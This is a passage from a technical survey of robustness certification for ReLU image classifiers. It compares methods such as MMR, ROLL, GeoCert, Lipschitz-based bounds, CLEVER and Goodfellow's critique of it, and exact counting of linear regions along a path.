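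Croce and colleagues also separated the two terms by training ten-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST with and without the region term. Without it, the average certified l2 radius fell from 0.68 to 0.13, but the average distance at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.15. Across the other networks, neither version had consistently larger attack distances. A larger d_B is therefore weak evidence that the nearest adversarial example is farther away.

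MMR makes the single-region certificate more informative. The next table compares average l2 radii for fully connected MMR networks. The last column gives the exact radius when Croce and colleagues could compute it, and otherwise the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Network | One region | With up to five neighbouring regions | Wong–Kolter certificate | Attack or exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
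| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 hidden layers | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

One region covers 13% to 47% of the attack distance on the first four networks and all of it on the fifth. These figures include the constraint that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which raises the bounds by about 20% on average.

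On the traffic-sign network, Croce and colleagues obtained the exact radius for 12,596 of 12,630 test images, which let them check the Carlini–Wagner attack. For 2,330 images, the attack returned a perturbation at least 10% longer than necessary, and in the worst case it was 235% longer. An attack can therefore seriously overestimate the radius for individual images even when its average looks accurate. The Carlini–Wagner attack also took longer to run, at 16,327 seconds compared with 1,701 for the region method.

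### Locally linear networks

Lee and colleagues also train for larger regions, but for a different purpose. Researchers often use the gradient to explain a prediction, and such an explanation is unreliable if a tiny change to the input gives a different gradient. Their method, ROLL (robust local linearity), therefore has no term for the decision boundary. Maximising |z_j|/‖∇z_j‖ directly makes optimisation difficult, so they penalise the two parts separately. For each unit, the penalty is

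‖∇z_j‖₂² + C·max(0, 1 − |z_j|)

with C setting the balance. The first part makes the unit's sum change slowly, and the second keeps it away from zero.

Computing the penalty with backward passes would take a very large number of them, because it needs the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues instead fix the activation pattern, which makes the network linear. They feed it an input of all zeros and then, for each input coordinate, an input with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the zero input's result from each of the others gives all the derivatives. On MNIST, this made a training step about 12 times faster than with backward passes. Estimating the penalty from three randomly chosen pixels instead of all 784 made it another nine times faster, so that a step took a little over twice as long as an ordinary one.

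ROLL raised the median l2 distance to the nearest face on MNIST from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy. A stronger penalty raised it to 0.0297 but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Even this larger distance is about a tenth of the 0.3 that Croce and colleagues use for testing. In the network trained with the stronger penalty, some regions were large enough to contain both 1s and 7s.

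Lee and colleagues also applied the method to an 18-layer residual network for colour photographs, each with about 270,000 input values. Exact region distances required too much computation here, so they instead searched near each image for the largest change in the gradient. The method reduced the median of these largest changes by only 6%.

"Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks" states that a stable gradient is different from robustness, since a gradient can be both stable and large. Its method, ROLL, increases d_B, the distance to the nearest face of the linear region, but does not control d_D, the distance to the decision boundary. An image could therefore be far from every face and still be close to a decision boundary within its own region.

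### Searching the region for an adversarial example

The single-region certificate covers only a ball that fits inside the region. A region may be very thin in one direction and long in others, so it can contain adversarial examples far outside that ball. Bastani and colleagues search the whole region. They fix each ReLU in the state it has at x, which makes the network's constraints linear, then use a linear program to find the nearest point, in l-infinity distance, that the network assigns to the runner-up class.

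Any point this search finds is a real adversarial example, so its distance is an upper bound on the robust radius. The bound may be too high, because a closer adversarial example could lie in another region or belong to a third class. If the decision boundary does not cross the region, the search finds nothing. For g at x = 0, the region runs from −10 to 0.5 and g is positive throughout, so the search gives no estimate. At x = 0.6, the search finds the exact distance of 0.352, while the certificate gives only 0.1.

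Bastani and colleagues tested a convolutional MNIST network with 99.08% accuracy. On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the linear program found adversarial examples within 20 levels for 7.15% of test images, and an earlier optimisation attack found them for 1.32%. They then fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples from the earlier attack. This reduced that attack's success rate to 0.99%, but the linear program's rate fell only to 6.97%. Fine-tuning on the linear program's examples reduced its rate to 5.03%.

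The solver took about 1.5 seconds per MNIST image because it added constraints only when a trial solution violated them. It took more than two minutes when it started with all the constraints. On a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network, the method took 10 to 15 seconds per image and found adversarial examples within 20 levels for 61.5% of test images. Searching one region for an upper bound on the radius is therefore feasible on much larger networks than finding the exact radius.

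### GeoCert and the search through neighbouring regions

When a face is closer than the decision boundary, the search must continue on the other side of the face to find the exact radius. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) does this with an algorithm called GeoCert. GeoCert keeps a list of faces and pieces of decision boundary, ordered by their distance from x, and starts with those in the input's own region. At each step it removes the closest item. If that item is a piece of decision boundary, its distance is the robust radius and the search ends. Otherwise GeoCert enters the region behind the face and adds that region's faces and pieces of decision boundary to the list.

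For g at x = 0, the list starts with faces at distances 0.5 and 10. GeoCert removes the face at 0.5, enters the region to the right, and adds the decision boundary at distance 0.952. The boundary is now the closest item on the list, so the search ends with 0.952 as the exact radius, without visiting the region below −10.

The method is correct because a straight line from x to any unexplored point must leave the explored regions through a face on the list, and that face is at least as close to x as the point is. No decision boundary can therefore be closer than the closest item on the list. The distance to that item never shrinks as the search continues, and it is a certified radius even if the search stops early.

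Measuring the distance to a face takes the most computation. The simple formula for d_B gives the distance to a whole hyperplane, but a face is a bounded piece of one, so each measurement takes a linear program for the l-infinity norm or a quadratic program for l2. A region can have as many faces as the network has hidden units. Jordan and colleagues reduce the work by discarding faces that lie beyond a known adversarial example. They also use an upper bound on the network's slope to postpone checking faces where the margin is too large for a decision boundary to be near. On a 40-unit network for all ten MNIST digits, this cut the average number of regions explored from 90.3 to 27.5.

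The GeoCert timing experiments used networks with 40 and 70 hidden units that distinguish 1s from 7s. GeoCert took between 1.3 and 21.9 seconds per image on average, depending on the network and norm. The mixed-integer program was faster in every case, taking 0.7 to 5.8 seconds. On a network with three layers of 20 units, neither method finished within five minutes. GeoCert's lower bounds were larger when time ran out, partly because the mixed-integer program tested only radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

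### The size of network these searches can handle

Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, fix the activation pattern one layer at a time, which reduces the number of optimisation problems. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, report that this method is up to ten times faster than GeoCert. Their own method avoids the optimisation problems altogether. It checks robustness within a fixed distance ε and uses the distance to the whole hyperplane in place of the distance to the face. The distance to the hyperplane is never larger than the distance to the face, so the search may enter unnecessary regions but misses none within ε. However, a decision hyperplane may come within ε only outside the region where it applies, and the algorithm then returns "unknown" unless it finds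 an adversarial example elsewhere.

Fromherz and colleagues compared the methods on 100 test images per network, with an l2 perturbation of 0.25 and a limit of two minutes per image. The table shows how many images each method failed to finish.

| Network | Hidden units | Fast Geometric Projections | GeoCert | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 60 | 1 | 9 | 33 |
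| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 120 | 37 | 73 | 100 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 180 | 37 | 80 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST with MMR, 4 layers of 200 | 800 | 1 | 41 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST with MMR, 20 layers of 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The MNIST networks used adversarial training alone. An MMR network with 2,000 units was easier to search than an adversarially trained one with 120, so the number of regions within ε matters more than the number of units. Perturbation size matters for the same reason. GeoCert finished most images on a 60-unit network here, but when Jordan and colleagues tried to compute full radii on a similar network, time ran out after the lower bounds had passed 1.3. Fromherz and colleagues also tested a convolutional CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, after training that strongly discouraged its units from switching. The search finished on all 100 images, but the network was both correct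 and provably robust on only 27%.

Programs that list every region in a given domain have recently become much faster, though only for networks with few inputs. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, enumerate regions in parallel to prove that control systems are stable. Their program listed 6.37 million regions of a network with 8 inputs and two layers of 256 units in just under 16 minutes on a 64-core processor. Two competing programs did not finish within an hour. A network that classifies MNIST images has 784 inputs, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of inputs, because there are more regions and finding the faces of each one takes longer.

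## The steepest slope near an input

The single-region certificate extends only to the nearest point where a unit switches, even if that unit barely affects the output. A guarantee can extend past that point if it uses the margin's largest slope anywhere in a ball around the input, instead of the slope at the input. Within the ball, the margin cannot fall faster than this largest slope, so the input must move at least a known distance before the margin reaches zero.

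### From an estimate to a guarantee

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) turns this idea into a bound. Let m_j = f_c − f_j be the margin of the predicted class c over a rival class j. Let L_j(R) be the largest value of ‖∇m_j(y)‖_q over all points y in the p-norm ball of radius R around x. This is the local Lipschitz constant of m_j on the ball, the fastest rate at which m_j changes between any two points in it.

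For a perturbation δ no longer than R, adding up the slopes along the straight path from x to x + δ gives the new margin:

m_j(x + δ) = m_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇m_j(x + tδ)·δ dt

By Hölder's inequality, the product inside the integral is never below −‖∇m_j(x + tδ)‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, and the path stays inside the ball, so it is never below −L_j(R)‖δ‖ₚ. Therefore

m_j(x + δ) ≥ m_j(x) − L_j(R)‖δ‖ₚ

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ₚ is smaller than m_j(x)/L_j(R). Taking the worst rival class gives

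robust radius ≥ min( R, min over j ≠ c of m_j(x) / L_j(R) )

This bound is the linearised distance, calculated with the largest slope in the ball instead of the slope at x, and capped at R. The cap is necessary because L_j(R) describes only the ball, and the network may be far steeper just outside it. The bound holds for every R, so one can try several values and keep the largest bound. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere and the bound equals the robust radius.

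On the one-input network g at x = 0, the margin is 1. A ball of radius 1 contains slopes of 0.1 and 2.1, so the bound is 1/2.1, or about 0.476. The true radius is about 0.952, exactly twice the bound. The bound is too small because it uses the slope of 2.1 for the whole distance, although the slope is only 0.1 for the first half unit. In a ball of radius 0.4, the largest slope is 0.1. Without the cap, the guarantee would be 1/0.1 = 10, far more than the true radius, but the cap reduces it to 0.4. The best choice is a ball that just reaches the switch at 0.5, which guarantees 0.5, the same as the single-region certificate.

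The choice of R can matter much more than this. At x = −12, where g is flat, the margin is 2 and the robust radius is about 12.95. A ball of radius 12.5 crosses one switch but contains no slope above 0.1. The ratio is 2/0.1 = 20, so the guarantee is capped at the ball's radius, 12.5. A ball of radius 13 also contains the steep part, and the guarantee drops to 2/2.1, or about 0.952.

For the network h, whose class never changes, the largest slope is 2 and the best guarantee at x = 0 is 0.5. The best guarantee for g is also 0.5, although h is infinitely robust and g is not. The bound avoids the dangerous error in the linearised distance, which was 10 for g, but it does not distinguish the two networks.

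Hein and Andriushchenko also explain why the ball should be small. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large areas and change sharply between classes, so the largest slope over the whole input space would describe only those sharp changes. In their experiments with kernel methods and one-hidden-layer networks, local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than global ones. They also recommend bounding the gradient of the difference between two logits, as the linearised distance does, because adding separate bounds for the two logits can give a much looser result.

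### The largest slope in a ReLU network

Hein and Andriushchenko assume that the outputs are differentiable everywhere, which is false for a ReLU network at the boundaries between regions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to ReLU networks. A straight path crosses finitely many boundaries, so the argument works on each segment between crossings, and the changes along the segments can be added together. Since the gradient is constant within a region, L_j(R) is the largest gradient norm among the regions that the ball meets. Calculating it requires one gradient per region, but a ball may meet far too many regions to list.

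Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, cover boundary points and networks with several outputs. At a boundary point, they use the generalised Jacobian, the set containing the Jacobians of all the adjoining regions and every weighted average of them. For g at x = 0.5, this set is the interval from −2.1 to −0.1. They prove that the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of any element of the generalised Jacobians in the ball, for any choice of input and output norms. Including the averages does not raise this maximum, since the norm of an average is at most the largest of the norms.

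Automatic differentiation can still compute the wrong slope at boundary points. The function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. PyTorch sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. A search that relied on this value would return twice the true Lipschitz constant. The error arises because two units switch at the same point of a one-dimensional input space. Jordan and Dimakis prove that automatic differentiation always returns a valid generalised Jacobian if the unit boundaries are in general position, which rules out such coincidences. This condition holds with probability one if the weights come from a continuous distribution.

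### Exact computation

Even approximating the steepest slope is hard. Jordan and Dimakis show that, for l1 or l-infinity perturbations, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the input dimension. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time to solve. The proof relates the Lipschitz constant to the size of the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected, which is among the hardest quantities to approximate.

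Their exact method, LipMIP, therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. It extends the mixed-integer program that Tjeng and colleagues used to compute robust radii. LipMIP reuses that program's on-off variables to describe the backward pass, in which an active unit passes the gradient on and an inactive one multiplies it by zero. The solver then searches the ball for the input with the largest gradient norm. If it runs out of time, its current upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is still valid.

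LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for an l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 on networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect it to work on large image classifiers and propose it mainly for checking faster methods.

### CLEVER

The best-known fast method is CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which Weng and colleagues introduced to estimate the bound for networks of any size. For one image and one rival class j, it works as follows:

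1. Draw 1,024 random points uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, with R = 5 in the experiments.
2. Compute the gradient of m_j at each point by backpropagation, and keep only the largest gradient norm in the batch.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, and the fitted value a is the estimate of L_j(R).
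5. Report the smaller of m_j(x)/a and R. For an attack that may aim at any class, take the smallest score over all rival classes.

The largest sampled gradient is usually smaller than the largest gradient in the ball, and the fit is meant to correct for this. It relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which says that the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent samples can approach only three families of distributions. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper bound, as the distribution of a bounded quantity's maximum should.

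The theorem applies only if a limiting distribution exists and does not collapse to a single value. Gradient norms in a ReLU network do not strictly meet this condition. They take finitely many values, each with a probability equal to its regions' share of the ball's volume, so the maximum of a large enough batch would almost always equal the largest of them. With 1,024 samples and an enormous number of regions, the maxima may still look continuously distributed. Weng and colleagues tested the fit and could not reject it at the 5% level for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network and the target. However, they had fitted the distribution to the same data, which makes rejection less likely. A good fit to the sampled maxima also does not show that the estimated upper endpoint is correct if no sample fell in the steepest regions.

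High dimensions make such a failure more likely. Half the volume of a 784-dimensional ball lies in the outermost 0.09% of its radius, so nearly every uniform sample from a ball of radius 5 around an MNIST image is about 5 away from the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples for Weng and colleagues' convolutional MNIST network at an average l2 distance of 1.5. The ball of radius 2.5, which contains those examples, holds about one part in 10²³⁶ of the larger ball's volume. CLEVER will practically never sample it, so the score depends on the slopes farther out being representative of those near the image.

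The full procedure computes 512,000 gradients per image and rival class, in 500 batches. On a single graphics card from 2017, each batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, both of which classify ImageNet photographs. At that rate, all 500 batches would take about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

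Most scores were below the attack distances, but some were above them and so cannot be valid lower bounds. On Inception-v3, the l2 score exceeded the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. The figure was at most 4% for MobileNet and ResNet-50. In some small networks, even the average score was too high. For an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, which stop rising above a set value, the average score for the least likely class was 3.31, compared with an attack distance of 2.35.

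Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the score and the attack distance may mean a stronger attack has yet to be found, but it may also mean only that the bound is pessimistic. For g, even an exact Lipschitz constant would leave a twofold gap, although no better attack exists.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that CLEVER estimates a lower bound but does not guarantee one, and that it shares the main weakness of attacks. Both depend on gradients, so both can make a model look robust when its gradients are uninformative.

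His first counterexample rounds every input up to the nearest of a set of levels before an ordinary, vulnerable network processes it:

s(x) = ceil(cx)/c

With c = 255 levels per unit, the rounding reduces the input to 8-bit precision, which hardly affects the predictions. But s is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a randomly sampled point is zero with probability 1. CLEVER therefore gives the network the highest possible score, as it would a constant function, even though the network is as easy to fool as before.

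CLEVER is intended only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a function with jumps does not have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the constant finite. The ramps can be made narrow enough that the probability of any sample landing on them is arbitrarily small.

A ReLU network can contain ramps because they consist of straight pieces. Suppose the input to g first passes through a staircase with steps 0.01 wide, and each ramp takes up a billionth of its step. The robust radius at x = 0 is still about 0.95, so the staircase has hardly changed the network's robustness. There is a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 samples miss the ramps, in which case CLEVER returns its maximum score of 5, which is too high. The true Lipschitz constant on the same ball is about 2.1 billion, which guarantees a radius of only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. No other ball raises the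 guarantee above 0.01, so the exact bound is nearly useless here.

Goodfellow next argues that because computers round numbers, any function they compute is either constant or moves in jumps, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. Taken literally, this would count against every Lipschitz bound, including certified ones. The narrower, practical problem is that a sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at both ends, can saturate until its computed gradient rounds to exactly zero. CLEVER then measures the function as flat. The user gets no warning when this happens, so a good score could mean either a robust model or a failed measurement.

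### The reply and what survives it

CLEVER's developers responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They point out that CLEVER uses logits, so saturation in the final probabilities does not affect it, and that it samples many points, so it is likely to escape a small area with misleading gradients. They also describe CLEVER as a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues developed to attack masked models. BPDA applies the rounding as usual when it computes the output, but it computes the gradient as if the rounding left the input unchanged, which is nearly true.

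They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet with two transformations that block gradients: rounding each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. The table gives average l2 scores for 100 images.

| Target class | No transformation | Rounding to 3 bits | JPEG compression | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
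| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations did not inflate the scores, so BPDA solves the problem for a rounding step that the designer knows about. The resulting score now estimates the slope of the network behind the rounding step. This is more useful here than estimating the full network's Lipschitz constant, which is infinite.

The reply does not discuss the version with ramps. BPDA would work there too if someone identified the ramps and replaced them, but automatic differentiation returns correct gradients, so no error would prompt anyone to look for them. A trained network could also contain thin, steep regions that do not belong to any separate component. Using logits does not help with saturation inside the network, although ordinary ReLUs avoid this problem because their slope is exactly 0 or 1.

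Goodfellow's main objection, that a CLEVER score guarantees nothing, is therefore correct, since some scores exceeded the distances of known attacks. His constructions do not show that CLEVER fails badly on ordinary networks, where most scores were below the attack distances. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) similarly describes such estimates as scalable and often tight but without a formal certificate.

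### Sampling and certified upper bounds

Sampling tends to underestimate the steepest slope in a ball, and certification tends to overestimate it. A sample can miss a steep region, which makes the estimated radius too large. A certified upper bound covers every region in the ball, but it may also cover combinations of active units that never occur together. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1. Each unit adds 1 to the slope when it is on. Near zero, either unit can be on, so a method that treats them independently must allow for both being on at once, and its bound is 2.

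The simplest certified bound multiplies the operator norms of the weight matrices. It is valid because, as Luo and colleagues show, the Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants, and a ReLU's constant is 1. But it ignores the input and assumes that the most sensitive directions of all the layers align. Fast-Lip, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, first determines which units can switch within the ball. LipSDP uses a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices, to constrain how the units can behave jointly.

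Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of these methods. The table shows the average error in the Lipschitz constant and the time taken, for the networks that distinguish 1s from 7s and for ten-input networks trained on synthetic data.

| Method | Result | 1s and 7s | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound | −42%, 0.33 s | −33%, 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37%, 20.6 s | +28%, 1.8 s |
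| LipMIP | Exact | 0%, 69 s | 0%, 39 s |
| LipMIP without whole-number constraints | Upper bound | +39%, 0.23 s | +362%, 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | +63%, 0.002 s | +388%, 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114%, 20.6 s | +39%, 2.7 s |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | +213%, under 0.001 s | +997%, under 0.001 s |

On the digit networks, CLEVER did little better than taking the largest sampled gradient. An estimate 37% too low makes the ratio of margin to slope about 1.6 times too large. The inflated ratio may still be within the robust radius, because the exact ratio is itself conservative, but the user cannot tell whether it is. On the synthetic data, the fitted curve overshot, so CLEVER's slope estimate was too high. Fast-Lip's error on the digits reduces the ratio to about 61% of its exact value, but the ratio is still guaranteed not to exceed the robust radius. Fast-Lip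 was also about 10,000 times faster than CLEVER.

The best certified method also differed between the two tasks, so no fixed correction would make their results comparable. In a separate experiment, the absolute errors of the estimates grew as a network trained, so an apparent rise in the Lipschitz constant during training may come partly from the estimation method.

### Recent certified bounds

RecurJac, a 2019 algorithm, tightened certified bounds by recursively computing upper and lower limits for every entry of the Jacobian, layer by layer. Later methods used such limits and also split the problem into cases. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), a 2022 method of this kind came close to the accuracy of mixed-integer programming on larger networks. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) developed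 a semidefinite program with a test that can confirm when its upper bound is exact. The program is impractical for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the input.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, replace one large semidefinite program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. At each layer, they compute every unit's sum at the centre of the ball and bound how far it can move within the ball. If a ReLU cannot switch, its slope is fixed at 0 or 1; otherwise, the method allows any slope between the two. A matrix carries the accumulated limits to the next layer. The computing time grows roughly in proportion to depth, and the result is always a valid upper bound in l2 norm. Two variants run faster. Fast uses a single multiplier per layer, and CF, the fastest, replaces the optimisation with a formula.

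The advantage in speed is clearest in deep networks. For a random ReLU network with five inputs and 25 layers of 60 units, LipSDP took 417 seconds, while Acc, the most accurate variant, took 36, Fast took 34 and CF took 0.3. Acc gave a bound of 0.002 for a ball of radius 1. LipSDP, whose bound covers the entire input space, gave 7.9, and the product of layer norms gave about 107,000. With 20 units per layer, however, Acc's bound was looser than LipSDP's (24.6 compared with 4.5), even though only Acc used information about the ball.

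The size of the ball has a large effect on the bounds, as the next table shows for a random five-layer network with 128 leaky ReLUs per layer. The Jacobian norm at the centre, 0.235, is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the product of layer norms is 67.

| Radius of the ball | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 15.2 |
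| 1/25 | 0.95 | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 10.9 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 |

At a radius of 1/625, Acc and Fast match the Jacobian norm, as expected when they can rule out any unit switching in the ball. The bound is then exact, but the guarantee extends no farther than that radius. At larger radii, the Jacobian norm may be far below the true Lipschitz constant or the bound may be far above it, and the table alone is not enough to tell which.

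Xu and Sivaranjani also computed certified radii for 20 randomly sampled inputs to an MNIST network trained with a penalty on the Jacobian norm. The network has three hidden layers of 128 ELUs. It is not piecewise linear, because ELUs are curved below zero, but the certificate works in the same way. They divided the margin by √2 times the bound from Fast, where the √2 allows for a difference between two logits. For the first input, a ball of radius 1/2 gave a certified radius of 0.0115. In a ball of radius 1/64, the largest slope was smaller and the ratio was about 0.0197, but the certified radius cannot exceed the ball's radius, so it was 0.0156. For the same reason, a ball of radius 1/128 gave only 0.0078. Keeping the best of eight balls for each input gave an average of 0.0122, about six times the average from the product of layer norms. These guarantees still cover only very small perturbations,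 whereas a PGD attack of l2 size 0.5 fooled the network on only 4.25% of test images.

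## Counting the regions between an input and a perturbed input

The linearised distance fails when hidden units switch on or off between the input and the decision boundary, and bounds that allow for such switches are often loose or slow to compute. Counting the switches seems to be a quick way to judge how far to trust the slope at the input, because the network should be nearly linear between an image and a perturbed copy if few units switch between them.

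### Counting by sampling

Let c(z) be the activation pattern at z as a list of 1s (on) and 0s (off). The crossing count between x and x + δ is the number of times an entry of this list changes as the input moves in a straight line from one to the other. It takes three steps to estimate:

1. Choose k + 1 evenly spaced points on the segment, from z₀ = x to z_k = x + δ.
2. Run the network on each point and record its activation pattern.
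3. Count the entries that differ between each point and the next, and add up these counts.

The estimate is the sum of ‖c(z_{i+1}) − c(z_i)‖₁ for i from 0 to k − 1. Novak and colleagues compute the same sum, which they call the number of transitions, along a closed path through horizontally shifted copies of an image. For units with three linear pieces, they record the active piece as 0, 1 or 2. The method needs only forward passes.

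The estimate never exceeds the true count, because a unit that is on at one point and off at the next must have switched at least once in between. It is too low if a unit switches twice between neighbouring samples, which leaves its entry unchanged. First-layer units switch at most once on a straight segment because their sums are linear in the input, so comparing the patterns at the two ends finds all their switches. Deeper units can switch back and forth because their boundaries bend.

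A network with one input, two first-layer units and one second-layer unit shows what sampling can miss:

v(x) = 1 − 40·max(0, u₁ − 2u₂ − 0.05), where u₁ = max(0, x − 0.3) and u₂ = max(0, x − 0.4)

The second-layer unit is on only between 0.35 and 0.45. Outside that interval v equals 1, and inside it v falls to −1 at x = 0.4, so the class is different between 0.375 and 0.425. Samples at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 detect the two first-layer switches but neither switch of the second-layer unit, so the estimated count is 2 instead of 4. All five samples have the same class.

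In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found that evenly spaced samples missed a change in the output of ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. As they varied the distance of an oncoming aircraft, the network advised a strong left turn over a short range inside a longer range where it advised a weak one. They also checked integrated gradients, a method that explains a prediction by averaging the gradient along a straight path. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the usual approximation, which samples gradients along the path, had an average error of 25% to 45%.

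### Stepping from boundary to boundary

Exact counting uses the same idea as finding the distance to the nearest face, but only along the segment. A program can find the next point on the segment where a unit switches, move there, update the activation pattern and repeat.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, ExactLine, finds the same switches one layer at a time. It starts with the whole segment and computes each first-layer sum at both ends. If a sum is a at one end and b at the other, and a and b have opposite signs, the unit switches a fraction a/(a − b) of the way from the first end to the second. These switches cut the segment into pieces, and the method repeats the process on each piece for the next layer.

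As v goes from 0 to 1, the first-layer sums rise from −0.3 to 0.7 and from −0.4 to 0.6, so the units switch at v = 0.3 and v = 0.4, which gives three pieces. The second-layer sum is −0.05 at 0, −0.05 at 0.3, 0.05 at 0.4 and −0.55 at 1. It changes sign at 0.35, halfway through the second piece, and at 0.45, one-twelfth of the way through the third. The count is 4, and this method doesn't require choosing a sampling density.

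A network with l ReLU layers of d units each can cut a segment into at most on the order of d^l pieces. But most units never switch between active and inactive along a given segment, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the method often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. The method also gives the network's output at the ends of each piece. Since the output is linear in between, these values are enough to find every change of class on the segment.

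### Paths, balls and the whole input space

"The number of linear regions" can mean the number along a line, in a ball around an input, or in the whole input space, and these counts can be very different. In a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, a straight line crosses each unit's hyperplane at most once, so it meets at most 101 regions. The whole input space contains 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰, if the hyperplanes are in general position, because every combination of on and off units then occurs somewhere. A ball around an input meets at least as many regions as any segment inside it, and usually far more, but no more than the whole space contains.

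Robustness depends on how the network behaves throughout the ball of allowed perturbations around an input, since an attacker may move in any direction. The crossing count covers only one line segment in that ball, while much of the theory concerns the whole input space. For example, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that composing layers can make the total number of regions grow exponentially. This result describes what a network could represent, not how it behaves near a particular image.

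A straight segment passes through one more activation region than the number of distinct points where units switch. Activation regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one never returns to it. A curved path can return, in which case the crossing count includes the same region more than once. The crossing count also exceeds the number of switching points when several units switch at the same point.

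Counting the regions over the whole input space is intractable. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the exact count is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region that they compare. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic formula. With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one region, under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes. Their proof turns a logic formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, in which case the output has a small bump near that assignment. The network therefore has more than one region exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

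With three or more hidden layers and n inputs, even guaranteeing an estimate within a factor of about 2ⁿ is NP-hard. Stargalla and colleagues show that an exact count can be done with polynomial memory under three of the definitions, although it may still take exponential time. On a line segment, ExactLine can still count the regions exactly, in polynomial time for a fixed number of layers.

### How many regions a path should meet

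A single line can cross exponentially many regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) cite a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth that a network can compute with only 3n + 4 units, so 34 units can produce 1,024 teeth. But adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases destroys most of the teeth. They therefore ask how many regions a path crosses when the weights and biases are random.

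Their answer follows from looking at one unit at a time. Let a(t) be the unit's sum without its bias at position t on the path, and let b be the bias. The unit switches wherever a(t) = −b. If b is random with probability density ρ, the expected number of switches is

∫ |a′(t)| ρ(−a(t)) dt

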